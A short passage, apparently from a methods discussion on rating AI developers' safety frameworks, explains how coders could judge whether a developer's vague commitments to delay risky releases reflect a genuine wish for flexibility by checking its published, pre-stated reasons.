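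Finally, a developer that wants flexibility in order to make better decisions can explain those decisions afterwards. If a framework says that the developer "may" delay a release when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and the developer releases such a model without delay, the coders could record whether it published its reasons. Because a developer can invent reasons afterwards, the coders should also check whether those reasons rely on considerations that it named before the decision. A developer that repeatedly explains its decisions this way would have a good case that it wanted flexibility to make better decisions, even if its framework gets a poor score for vagueness.
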